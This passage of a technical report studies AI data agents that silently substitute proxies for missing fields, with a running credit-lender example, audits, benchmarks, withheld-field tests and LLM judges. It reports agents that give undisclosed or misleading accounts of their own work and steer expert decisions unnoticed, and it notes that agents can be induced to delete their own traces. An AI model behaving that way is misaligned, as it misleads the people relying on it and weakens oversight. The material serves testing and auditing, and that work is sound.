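Silent failures fell from 10.5% to 8.2%, or from 18 requests to 14. Two other test sets showed the same pattern, and the total over all 693 requests fell from about 57 to 45, a modest but consistent gain. On one of those sets, PlanPool raised more of the needed points than the planning instruction did but got slightly fewer answers right (67.1% against 69.8%), because an agent that guesses is sometimes right.

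PlanPool also can't make an agent ask a question it never thinks of. For example, an agent that takes *median_income* to mean customers' incomes won't add a question about the column's meaning to the pool. Even on these tasks, an eighth of the needed points went unraised.

The simulated user also held the answer to every question the researchers considered necessary. The lender's manager has no incomes to supply, so the wording of the question matters more. A manager who has never seen the table is likely to say yes to "Shall I use *median_income*?" The manager would have a reason to say no if the agent asked, "We have no customers' incomes. Would the median for each postcode be good enough?" If the manager says yes to that question, the lender has at least chosen the proxy knowingly.

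### Defining terms in advance

Companies can answer some questions before anyone asks them. With a semantic layer, someone decides once what counts as an active customer or a late payment, and the agent looks the term up instead of working it out from field names. The lender's layer might include these entries:

```yaml
customer_income:
  meaning: yearly income of an individual customer
  field: none
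  if_requested: reply that we hold no customer incomes
postcode_income:
  meaning: median income in a postcode
  field: area_income.median_income
  do_not_use_for: decisions about individual customers
```

The first entry is unusual because it defines something the lender doesn't have. Without that entry, an agent that looks up "income" would find only the postcode figure, and the layer would make the agent more likely to substitute that figure for income.

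How well this works depends on whether the agent can bypass the definitions. Zhang describes a guarantee "by construction", in which the system gives the agent no way to express the faulty operation. The lender's agent could not write the postcode query if it could request only defined terms and the software enforced the restriction in the second entry. Similarly, Chethan's factory agent stopped inventing station names once it had to pick from a list.

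Such an agent also can't answer questions that use terms nobody has defined. If the manager asks which customers are "risky" and the layer has no entry for the word, a strict system has to refuse. Most companies would find that frustrating, since they bought the agent to answer questions they had not foreseen. If the agent can fall back on the raw tables, it chooses its own proxy for the undefined term, as before, and the user may trust the answer more because other answers came from approved definitions.

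The museum example shows that a definition can rely on a term that is itself undefined. The agent had a definition of a vulnerability score as the Conservation Priority Index multiplied by an environmental risk factor, but it had no formula for the index. A field with a similar name was available as a substitute.

More documentation doesn't necessarily help an agent notice what is missing. In another condition, Li and colleagues started the agent with the whole schema, every field description and all the available definitions in the conversation. It asked fewer questions than an agent that had to look things up, and got fewer answers right on all three test sets (69.6% against 74.3% on the set of 171). They suspect that the extra material made it confident too early. They had deliberately left the needed definitions out of that material, so the result applies to incomplete documentation,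 which is what most companies have.

Complete definitions would not prevent every failure either. To select their tasks, Li and colleagues ran the agent with all the clarifications supplied in advance, and it still failed on 129 of 300 requests in one collection and 375 of 600 in the other. Some of the SQL was hard, and the clarifications covered the user's intentions and the specialist terms but left open smaller choices about how to write the query.

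A user's definition can also be wrong. The user's formula for the Conservation Priority Index adds three ratings of an artifact's importance, multiplies the sum by ten minus a condition number, and divides by 30. The condition number is 1 for excellent and 10 for critical. An artifact in critical condition therefore scores zero and ranks last on a list meant to show what needs urgent care, while an equally important one in excellent condition gets the highest score. The benchmark counts the query as correct because it follows the user's formula, and by Li and colleagues' measure it is a grounded success. In a real museum, answers to later questions about conservation priorities would repeat the mistake until someone noticed that the most damaged artifacts were ranked last.

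An error in the formula is still easier to fix than an agent's improvised choice, because the formula is written down in one place. A conservator can find it, and correcting it once fixes every later answer.

### Checking queries as they run

Some mistakes show up only when a query runs on the data. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) first examines the failures of DS-STAR, an existing data-analysis agent that already checks its own work repeatedly. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of 1,054 benchmark tasks, and 405 of those failures (69.8%) were silent errors. One task required putting two top-five rankings side by side, but the agent joined them without matching the ranks and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

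Their own system, RADAR, makes the agent work through a small set of structured operations, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. Each operation names its inputs, so the program that runs it can compare the request with what earlier operations found. One rule covers filters on text. Suppose the lender's agent wants only active customers and the *status* field uses the words "open", "frozen" and "closed":

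1. The agent inspects the *status* column. RADAR records the values it finds and counts the distinct ones, *d*.
2. RADAR checks that the recorded list is complete. The column must have at least one value and no more than a set limit *τ*, so 0 < *d* ≤ *τ*, and the list must contain exactly *d* values with no repeats.
3. The agent submits a query with the filter `status = 'active'`.
4. RADAR compares "active" with the list. Since the list is complete and lacks the word, it rejects the query and returns the three real values.
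5. The agent revises the filter, perhaps to "open".

If RADAR had only a sample of the column, it would have let the query run, because "active" might have been among the values outside the sample. Other rules reject joins with no matching condition, like the one that produced the 25 rows, and field names that appear in none of the inputs. An empty result is sometimes right, so when a filtered query returns nothing, RADAR still delivers the result but adds information about the values involved.

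RADAR made 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, and delivered nothing in 24 cases, compared with 84. Errors in transforming data, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers. Errors of scope or selection, such as taking the wrong data for the question, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, so their share of silent errors rose from about two-fifths to more than half.

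The postcode query would pass every check described above. The field exists, and the text rule doesn't apply because the filter is numerical. The join specifies its matching condition, both tables have a postcode, and the result has 412 rows of the expected type. RADAR leaves interpreting the request to the language model, which is where this error began. The scope figure doesn't measure how often agents use proxies, because the category covers many other mistakes. The benchmarks also come with reference answers, so the right data are normally available. If anything, a missing field should be harder to handle, since the agent has no better field to find when it revises its query.

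A stricter program could detect one sign of this proxy without knowing anything about income. The query attaches the same row of *area_income* to every customer in a postcode, so the program could count the matches and report that the 412 customers share only, say, 37 income figures. That should make an agent or a reader suspicious, because real incomes rarely coincide like that. The rule would also flag harmless joins, such as attaching a branch's address to each of its customers, so it would work better as a warning than as a reason to reject the query.

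### Recording assumptions with the answer

Zhang proposes that an agent's answer should carry the conditions under which it holds. An output has six parts, which for the lender would look like this:

| Part | In the lender's case |
|---|---|
| Claims | "412 customers can afford a higher credit limit." |
| Plan | The SQL query |
| Result | The 412 rows |
| Descriptor | The database delivered all the rows, and the count is exact |
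| Basis | *customers* as it stood this morning, *area_income* as the marketing department bought it |
| Interpretation assumptions | A postcode's median income stands for each customer's income; £50,000 is enough |

The data system can fill in the middle rows itself and then check some claims mechanically. Suppose it had delivered only the first 100 rows, along with the total of 412. Twelve of those 100 customers have limits below £1,000. If the agent says that 12 of the 412 selected customers have such low limits, a program can reject the claim, because the agent has not seen the other 312 rows and the true number could be anything from 12 to 324. Zhang counts a claim as certified only if it is true for every result that fits the recorded facts.

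By that standard, the system can certify that 412 customers have limits below £5,000 and live in postcodes with a median above £50,000, as recorded in the two tables. Zhang's method never certifies claims about the world, so the system cannot certify that these customers can afford more credit.

A check that reads only the database records cannot certify that a query represents what the manager wanted. Two managers might type the same question for different purposes. One intends to raise limits automatically and needs to know what each customer earns. The other is planning a mailshot and would be happy with a list of people in prosperous districts. The records are the same for both, so the check must give both managers the same result, even though the query suits only one of them.

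A second language model could read both the question and the SQL and judge whether they match. In Zhang's terms, this could at best give a statistical guarantee, such as "95% of the answers we release match the request". Measuring that rate requires a trusted set of human judgements, and the rate describes the answers as a group, so any single answer may still not match its request. Each answer's interpretation should therefore be marked as uncertified unless a person has confirmed it.

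Zhang also anticipates that a system could comply with little effort by marking every claim as uncertified, since it would then never make an unsupported one. Zhang therefore scores systems on how often they answer, how many of their answers carry valid certificates, and how many make unsupported claims. A system that marks everything as uncertified scores perfectly on the first and third measures but gets zero on the second. The standard notice under a chat window that AI can make mistakes has much the same defect, since it appears under good and bad answers alike.

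The scheme is still an untested research agenda, and its weakness is the last row of the table. The system has a record of which rows it delivered, but only the agent can report that it used a postcode's median income as a customer's income, and it may not have detected the substitution. The models that Xu and colleagues tested often didn't mention an open choice, even when explicitly told to state important assumptions. An agent that does the same would leave some assumptions out of the record too, and an incomplete record may look more complete than an ordinary sentence does.

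### A disclosure for the lender's manager

A useful disclosure lets the manager decide what to do next without opening the trace. The lender's agent could write:

> We have no record of what individual customers earn, so I can't tell you who can afford a higher limit. I can give you a list of 412 customers with limits below £5,000 who live in postcodes where the median income is above £50,000. I chose both thresholds. Many of these customers will earn much less than their postcode's median, and many who earn more will be missing from the list. I haven't looked at rent or debts. Postcodes can also reflect race, so I'd ask that the fair-lending team see the list before it is used for credit offers. Some customers have their salary paid into an account with us. Shall I use a year of those deposits instead?

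The message begins with the missing income data because a manager in a hurry may read no further. It then claims only what the tables support. Zhang makes the same point formally, arguing that an output can avoid an obligation only by claiming less. If the message said "412 customers can afford a higher credit limit" and added a footnote about postcode medians, the claim would still be false.

An agent is unlikely to include the warning about race unprompted. The lender could attach it to the postcode field in its semantic layer, so that the agent would only have to copy it.

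The offer at the end also matters because it gives the manager an alternative to compare with the postcode list. Someone who sees only one list will be tempted to use it.

The disclosure also has to stay with the data when someone shares it. If the manager exports the list to a spreadsheet and sends it to a colleague, the colleague will see the column headings but not the agent's message. The query should therefore call the column `postcode_median_income` instead of `income`. This takes little effort and lets people who never spoke to the agent see which proxy it used.

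The agent leaves out many of its other assumptions, such as how it treated closed accounts, joint accounts and customers with no postcode. Most of these choices would barely change the list, and a manager who has to read fifteen assumptions may miss the one that makes the list unusable.

### Whether people act on what an agent tells them

Disclosure helps only if the person who reads it makes their own decision. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a randomized trial published by Anthropic in October 2026, gives some reason to doubt that people do. In the trial, 50 professionals with experience of causal analysis used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended whether to extend the programme or stop it.

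The analysis in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure a farm's productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating cost, which resembles the proxy choices covered in this report. The others were which statistical method to use, which farms to include, and whether to give large farms more weight. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, and the analysts didn't know about the coin.

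Analysts in the trial chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the trial. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

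The effect on the recommendation itself is less certain. The agent's lean on that question moved the recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips on the earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The earlier choices about measurement seem to have settled much of the result before the analysts reached that question.

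Herdağdelen and colleagues varied which option the agent favoured but did not vary disclosure, and every analyst could see that there was something to decide. Seeing the choice was not enough to make analysts weigh it independently. Cornelißen reports that the agent gave its view before the analyst did in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option.

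Following the agent was also reasonable because both options were defensible, so an analyst with no strong view lost little by accepting a plausible argument. The analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Accepting the postcode list would not be reasonable, and a credit manager who reads "we have no record of what individual customers earn" has a much stronger reason to object. The 86% is therefore a poor forecast of how often managers would accept an openly disclosed bad proxy. It is better evidence about close calls and cases where an agent recommends a proxy instead of only disclosing it.

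The influence did not depend on the coin either. Cornelißen reports that when the researchers gave the agent no side to argue for, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. An ordinary agent also tends to favor certain options, which could push many analysts in the same direction.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of whether experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an agent. According to Cornelißen's summary, the researchers suggest, among other things, having the agent make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Turner thinks a well-written file of standing instructions could get an agent to state its choices and explain why an analyst might choose differently. The trial tested neither idea. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that an instruction alone would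 work only some of the time.

For the lender, the easiest precaution is for the agent to ask "What would show you that a customer can afford more?" before it names any data field. The manager will probably mention income or existing debts, and can then judge the postcode median against their own standard.

### How many questions are too many

Answering an agent's questions takes up time that people bought the agent to save. Li and colleagues tested an agent that had to ask a fixed number of questions. It got 64.9% of the requests right with two questions and 88.9% with ten, which is better than PlanPool did. But on average, 2.9 of the ten questions concerned details that didn't matter and 1.8 had no answer in the task, so about half were wasted. Going from two questions to ten took roughly 30 extra questions for each additional correct answer.

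Thirty questions are worth asking if they prevent one wrong decision about hundreds of people's credit, but not if the manager only wants a rough number for a meeting. Unlike the simulated user, real users also get bored. Anthropic observed that users sometimes tuned out its coding agent's repeated requests for permission to act, and it added a mode in which the agent presents its whole plan at the start and the user approves or edits it once. People can click through approval requests without reading them, whereas a question like "Which kind of income do you mean?" needs a reply. But a manager who has already answered several such questions may just tell the agent to choose.

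Zhang suggests that an agent can ask fewer questions by asking what a phrase means only if its plausible readings give different results. The agent could run the query under each reading and ask the user only when the difference matters. Suppose a manager asks for customers who joined "recently". If 40 customers joined in the past three months and 41 in the past six, the agent can pick one period and briefly mention its choice. If the numbers are 40 and 900, it should ask.

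This test doesn't work for a proxy, because the agent can't run the query on incomes that nobody recorded. It could compare the postcode medians with salary deposits, and a large disagreement would be a good reason to stop, but agreement would not prove much if both measures missed the same customers. When a concept in the request has no matching field, the agent has to treat that as the reason to ask about or disclose its assumption. One question or sentence is usually enough, so saving time is a weak reason to leave it out.

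## Auditing and testing agent-chosen proxies

An agent often doesn't notice that it has substituted a proxy, so it can't ask about the proxy or disclose it. The lender therefore needs a way to check an answer such as "412 customers can afford a higher credit limit" after the agent gives it. The lender should also test how often the agent gives answers that rely on undisclosed proxies before connecting the agent to its data.

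### Auditing an answer

An auditor who has the manager's question, the query that ran and the written answer can work through six steps:

1. Match each term in the question to a field in the query.
2. Mark the terms that have no matching field, and any numbers in the query that nobody asked for.
3. Compare the substitute with true values for a sample of cases.
4. Rerun the query with other defensible substitutes and report the range of results.
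5. Compare the results for different groups.
6. Check that the written answer names both the missing information and its substitute.

The first two steps give this table for the lender's query:

| In the question | In the query | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "customers" | `customers.customer_id` | Matches, though the list may include closed accounts |
| "higher credit limit" | `credit_limit < 5000` | Relevant field, but the agent chose the cut-off |
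| "can afford": income | `median_income > 50000` | No matching field; a postcode figure stands in, and the agent chose the cut-off |
| "can afford": rent and debts | Nothing | Missing |

The auditor has to look up what each field measures, because comparing names alone would let `median_income`, a postcode median, pass as income. The column headings in the result don't show the difference either, because the query renamed that field `income`.

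For the third step, suppose the lender has 3,000 customers with limits below £5,000, including the 412 on the list. The auditor collects payslips from 100 customers on the list and 100 of the other 2,588. Of these, 58 of the listed customers and 20 of the unlisted ones earn more than £50,000. At those rates, the list contains about 239 people who earn that much and leaves out about 518. An auditor who checked only the names on the list would find that 58% were correct, but would not learn that the list leaves out more than two-thirds of the customers who earn more than £50,000. The estimate of 518 has a 95% confidence interval of about 350 to 750, and it could be further off if the customers who send payslips differ from those who don't. Even if the true number were 350, the list would miss more than half of the customers it should include.

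In the fourth step, the auditor tries other substitutes. The results might look like this:

| Substitute for "can afford" | Customers selected | Of those, on the agent's list |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode median above £50,000 (the agent's choice) | 412 | 412 |
| Postcode median above £45,000 | 690 | 412 |
| Salary deposits equivalent to more than £50,000 a year before tax | 530 | 170 |
| Salary deposits minus rent and loan payments, above a set amount | 365 | 118 |

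The count ranges from 365 to 690. The last column matters more to the manager, who wants names. It shows that most of the 412 drop out once the query uses salaries. Lowering the postcode cut-off would not have revealed this, because that tests only the cut-off, not the proxy. The auditor should also write down the alternatives before running any of them, because it is tempting to stop at the first one that agrees with the agent.

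The group comparison uses the adverse impact ratio and, again, a sample that includes people not on the list. In the last step, the agent's one-sentence answer fails because it mentions neither the missing incomes nor the postcodes.

Matching the terms and reading the answer take a few minutes, and a program could help by printing each field's description beside the question. Collecting payslips could take weeks, so the lender would probably do it only for answers used to decide who is offered credit.

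### How much reruns can change

Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how much an answer can change when an agent makes different reasonable choices. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment in which 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The study gave the question to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each 20 times.

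They also asked the agents to reproduce 72 published estimates from the paper that had prompted the original experiment. That paper left four choices undocumented, including how to treat 999,996, a code for "no answer" in a column of household incomes. An agent that overlooked the code would treat it as an income of nearly a million. The number of respondents in an analysis varied by up to about 1,000 depending on how the agents made such choices.

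Without the original code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the published estimates exactly, on average. But once both agents knew the statistical model, they got the direction and significance of more than 91% of the estimates right. The undocumented choices therefore affected the exact figures much more than the conclusions. The lender can't assume its own list is equally robust, because whether a customer gets an offer depends on which side of a cut-off they fall.

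When the agents tested the hypothesis themselves, their written conclusions were less reliable than their estimates. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 10% of runs with a neutral prompt and in 90% with a prompt that told it to look for supporting results. Its estimates barely changed, but with the second prompt it dropped the rule for turning them into a verdict. An auditor should therefore work out the conclusion from the estimates instead of accepting the agent's summary.

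Rerunning the agent can't fully replace choosing alternatives by hand. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and that Claude Code tried nearly three times as many models as Codex. But when the outcome was a composite scale of attitudes to social policy, both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' estimates in the same direction. The researchers suspect that the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of survey items than the human teams did. If agents also tend to build similar proxies for "can afford", 20 reruns could agree closely and all share the same flaw.

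The other study, *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026), gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to show no link. Both had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, but they could choose whom to include, what to adjust for and how to construct the outcome.

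Both agents succeeded. The first found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower) on a scale from 0 to 27. Converted to the same units, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the two results conflict less than the agents' stated conclusions do. The second agent had mainly produced a less precise estimate, then reported it as no evidence of a link. The demonstration reported only one result from each agent, so it shows that agents can do this but not how often they would.

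Fa and Culjak conclude that a claim produced with an agent's help should come with a serious attempt to refute it, since agents have made such attempts take little effort. The lender could tell a second agent to find the defensible substitute for income that removes the most names from the list. If the second agent can remove at most 20 of the 412 names, the manager has some reason to trust the list. If it can remove 242, as the salary deposits do, the manager should stop using the list.

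### What to log

Most of the audit is impossible without a record of what the agent saw and did. Drawing on Zhang's proposals, the lender would need to keep:

- the manager's question, the agent's instructions and everything the model wrote
- the schema and field descriptions that the agent saw
- each query, its result and whether the result was complete
- the version of the data, the model and the tools
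- an interpretation record, which states what the agent took the measure, the population and the period to be, and how it handled blanks, duplicates and ties

The agent has to supply the interpretation record, but the surrounding system should write everything else. Zhang cites evidence that people can induce agents to delete their own traces, and therefore argues for a log that the agent cannot write to and nobody can alter. If the law requires the lender to erase a customer's data, the log should record the deletion so that later auditors know which answers they can no longer check.

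Even a sincere account from the agent is not enough to verify its choice of proxy. An agent that mistook *median_income* for a customer's income will report that it used the customer's income. Asking how sure it is may not help either, since in one study that Zhang cites, reasoning models' reported confidence had almost no correlation with whether they were right (*r* = 0.07).

The auditor also cannot recover a missing log by asking the model again. Companies change their hosted models without renaming them, and a model may answer the same prompt differently even on its most predictable setting. Zhang mentions a report of 80 distinct outputs from 1,000 runs of one prompt. A rerun is useful for testing because it shows what the agent might do now, but it is weak evidence of how the agent produced the list of 412.

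Lin and colleagues classified how models had made defective questions answerable. They had to exclude 4,801 failed responses to questions with part of the schema withheld, because they could no longer tell which version of the schema each model had seen. Those responses could have shown how often models turn to a proxy when a field they need is missing.

### A withheld-field test

A lender can test an agent before using it by hiding information that the tester knows:

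1. Take a database that does record the field, such as a test copy with verified incomes.
2. Write questions that need the field, and compute the correct answers.
3. Remove the field, along with any descriptions, sample rows and other columns from which someone could reconstruct it. Leave plausible proxies, such as the postcode median, in place.
4. Put each question to the agent and record whether it asks, declines, uses a proxy and says so, uses a proxy without saying so, or fabricates a value.
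5. Put the same questions to the agent with the field restored.

The last step is to add a control arm of questions that warrant no objection. Without it, an agent that objected to every question would get a perfect score. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) explains that AbstentionBench, a general test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, includes answerable ones for this reason.

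Here are invented results for two agents, with 100 questions in each condition:

| Response | Agent A, field withheld | Agent A, field present | Agent B, field withheld | Agent B, field present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 10 | 2 | 38 | 31 |
| Declines | 8 | 1 | 34 | 22 |
| Uses a proxy and discloses it | 27 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Uses a proxy without disclosing it | 50 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Fabricates a value | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
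| Uses the real field | – | 93 | – | 43 |

When the field is withheld, agent B is open about the problem in 92 cases and agent A in only 45. But agent B also asks or declines in 53 cases where the answer was in the database. It is cautious in both conditions and only slightly better than agent A at telling them apart. Withholding the field raises the share of questions on which the agent asks or declines by 19 points for agent B and 15 for agent A.

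Which agent to choose depends on how often fields are missing in real use. If one question in ten needs a missing field, out of 1,000 questions agent A gives 91 answers based on an undisclosed proxy or an invented value, and agent B gives 17. But agent B needlessly asks or declines 477 times, compared with 27 for agent A. A credit department might accept that many needless questions and refusals, while a marketing team would probably stop using the agent within a week.

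Because the tester still has the true incomes, the test can also measure how wrong each proxy answer was. The tester could repeat it with no proxy in the database, with only the postcode median, and with both the postcode median and salary deposits, to see whether the agent picks the best available substitute. Agent A's 50 undisclosed proxies in 100 questions are compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 60%. New questions would add more information than repeated runs of the same question.

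### Has anyone run one?

The closest published test is by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*. They took questions about spreadsheets and CSV files that had known answers, then altered the files or the questions to make the questions unanswerable. In 396 cases, they either deleted a field that the question needed or reworded the question to need a field that didn't exist. An automatic check and a panel of ten experts confirmed that no reliable route to the answer remained. The models worked as agents with tools for running code.

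Shi and colleagues gave a response 1 point if the model declined or asked for clarification and gave the right reason, half a point if it noticed the problem but still gave a speculative or substitute answer, and 0 otherwise. Of the eight models, GPT-5.5 had the highest average at 24.2%, followed by Qwen3.7-Max at 14.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 13.6%. These averages cover seven kinds of damage, some harder to spot than a missing field. The models averaged 16.5% when something was missing, but only 0.5% when two columns or records conflicted.

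On one of the two datasets, the models failed to give a valid refusal in nearly 3,700 responses. Of these failures, 74.8% were unsupported answers with no indication of a problem. In some of the others, the model identified the data as insufficient but continued anyway.

The test falls short of a full withheld-field test in two ways. First, the half-point category combines disclosed proxies with vague guesses, and the zero category combines undisclosed proxies with fabrications and unusable output. Second, the answerable files don't show how often a model asks a needless question. The researchers used them to count how often harmless alterations, such as shuffled columns or changed units, broke an answer that the model had previously got right.

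Lin and colleagues have a proper control, the original version of each of their 1,800 defective questions. Besides the plain request for SQL and the warning about possible errors, they tried a prompt that said outright that the question was flawed, which was true only of the defective questions. The table gives percentages for five of the sixteen models.

| Model | Plain: defects noticed | Warning: defects noticed | Warning: originals answered | Assertion: defects noticed | Assertion: originals answered |
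|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2 | 67.3 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7 | 71.7 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.2 | 70.6 | 99.5 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2 | 89.8 | 45.5 | 97.8 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5 | 72.3 | 73.7 | 96.8 | 0.4 |

Here "answered" means that the model wrote SQL, right or wrong. After a warning, DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the defective questions but refused more than half of the sound ones. Qwen3.5-397B apparently accepted the false assertion as true and refused nearly every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed most defects without a prompt, but the false assertion misled it the least of these five models.

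Only 200 of the defective questions involved a withheld part of the schema. Even after the warning, the models gave the right reason for just 47% of these. So published tests show that models often fail to notice a missing field, but they don't show how often models use a proxy instead without disclosing it.

### Why execution accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually compare systems by execution accuracy, which requires a reference query for every question. Benchmark builders tend to leave out questions about missing fields because nobody can write a reference query for them. An agent could therefore score 100% and still use a proxy whenever a field is missing. Lucky guesses also count as successes under execution accuracy, which is why Li and colleagues introduced grounded success.

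A proxy can pass a test even when its results are compared with those of a reference query. Suppose a test database has ten customers, and the ones who earn more than £50,000 happen to be those who live in postcodes with a median income above £50,000. The postcode query and the correct query then return the same customers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, found 688 pairs of different questions in the Spider benchmark whose reference queries gave identical results on the supplied database. Only 0.44% of those pairs still matched when the researchers ran the queries on several databases with different contents.

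The reference queries are often wrong too. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two widely used benchmarks with an AI reviewer, and human experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in the part of Spider 2.0-Snow with public reference queries. In both, the most common fault was that the query writers had misunderstood the data or the schema.

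Some of these errors are themselves proxies. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a field that also counts kindergarten. Several others ask who posted something, but the reference queries look up who edited it. An agent would lose a point for objecting to either substitution and gain one for making it.

To measure the effect, Jin and colleagues took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed it and retested 16 systems. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. Another system fell from second place to eleventh. With only 100 questions, a difference of two or three answers can move a system several places, so the new ranking is also uncertain. About 30% of the faulty examples counted in the 52.8% are ambiguous questions, which reviewers may disagree about.

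The errors also complicate the control arm. Lin and colleagues took their "sound" originals from BIRD and an earlier Spider benchmark, so some objections they counted as needless may have been justified. This can't explain a model that refuses 99.6% of the originals, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret. Anyone building a withheld-field test should have a person check the questions in both conditions.

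### Abstention with a promised error rate

Some developers want the system to withhold doubtful answers and to guarantee how often it will be wrong. Liu and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, called conformal abstention:

1. For each question, the model writes 50 queries.
2. A program groups the queries that return the same result. The share in the largest group is the confidence score.
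3. On a set of questions with known answers, the developer finds a cut-off score at which the system answers wrongly on no more than 10% of questions.
4. In use, the system answers only when the score reaches the cut-off.

If new questions resemble the calibration questions, the method guarantees that wrong answers will make up at most 10% of all questions on average. Abstentions don't count as wrong, so a system that answers half its questions could stay within this limit even if one in five of its answers were wrong.

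The promise also depends on correct labels in the third step, which usually come from matching results on one database. Liu and colleagues asked two SQL experts, who did not know the automatic labels, to judge two models' answers. By the experts' labels, the risk was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for the other. Checking results on several databases was stricter but not reliably better. The experts judged that more than a third of the answers this check rejected were wrong, as were 15% to 18% of those it accepted.

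Better labels still wouldn't make the method detect a proxy, because its confidence score measures agreement among queries. If all 50 queries use *median_income*, the score is 100% and the system releases the answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover questions with missing fields if the calibration set has none. A developer could add questions with withheld fields and label every undisclosed proxy as wrong, but the score would remain high for any proxy that the model chooses consistently.

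### Language models as judges

People can't read every answer in a large test, so researchers often have another model classify them. This can work well for a narrow task. Lin and colleagues used two judge models to decide whether a response had noticed a defect, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators on 2,160 responses. Agreement between the judges and the annotators was about 0.94 to 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing each model's verdicts on its own output barely changed the results, so the judges were not noticeably favouring it.

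Those judges had a large advantage, however, because their instructions stated that every question was defective and named the type of defect. A judge that reviews the lender's daily answers gets no such hint. Models also tend to share default interpretations, so it may read *median_income* the same way the agent did. Zhang cites findings that judges have particular trouble with elaborately written wrong answers. In one setting, elaborate writing raised the judges' rate of confident errors from 1.5% to 7.9%.

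Agreement is also weaker on harder judgements. In the abstention study, Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer flag questions whose reference query looked faulty. Both experts judged the query faulty for 54.8% of the flagged questions, compared with 20.0% of a control group. The flags were informative, but nearly half were wrong by the experts' standard.

Human checks can also make the judges look more accurate than they are. Lin and colleagues had people verify the judges' classifications of model errors, but the form already showed the judges' verdict wherever the two judges agreed. The researchers call this an assisted validation, since people tend to accept an answer that is already filled in. Annotators should make their own decision before they see the model's.

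In a withheld-field test, the tester knows which field is missing and which proxies remain, so a program can find most substitutions by searching the SQL. A judge model then only has to decide whether the written answer disclosed the substitution, and a person can check a sample of those decisions.

In daily use, the lender could plant known cases among the answers that the judge reviews. If it plants 50 answers with undisclosed postcode medians and the judge flags 35, the judge misses about 30% of such answers. The planted answers should include other proxies, because a judge that detects postcodes may still miss job titles.
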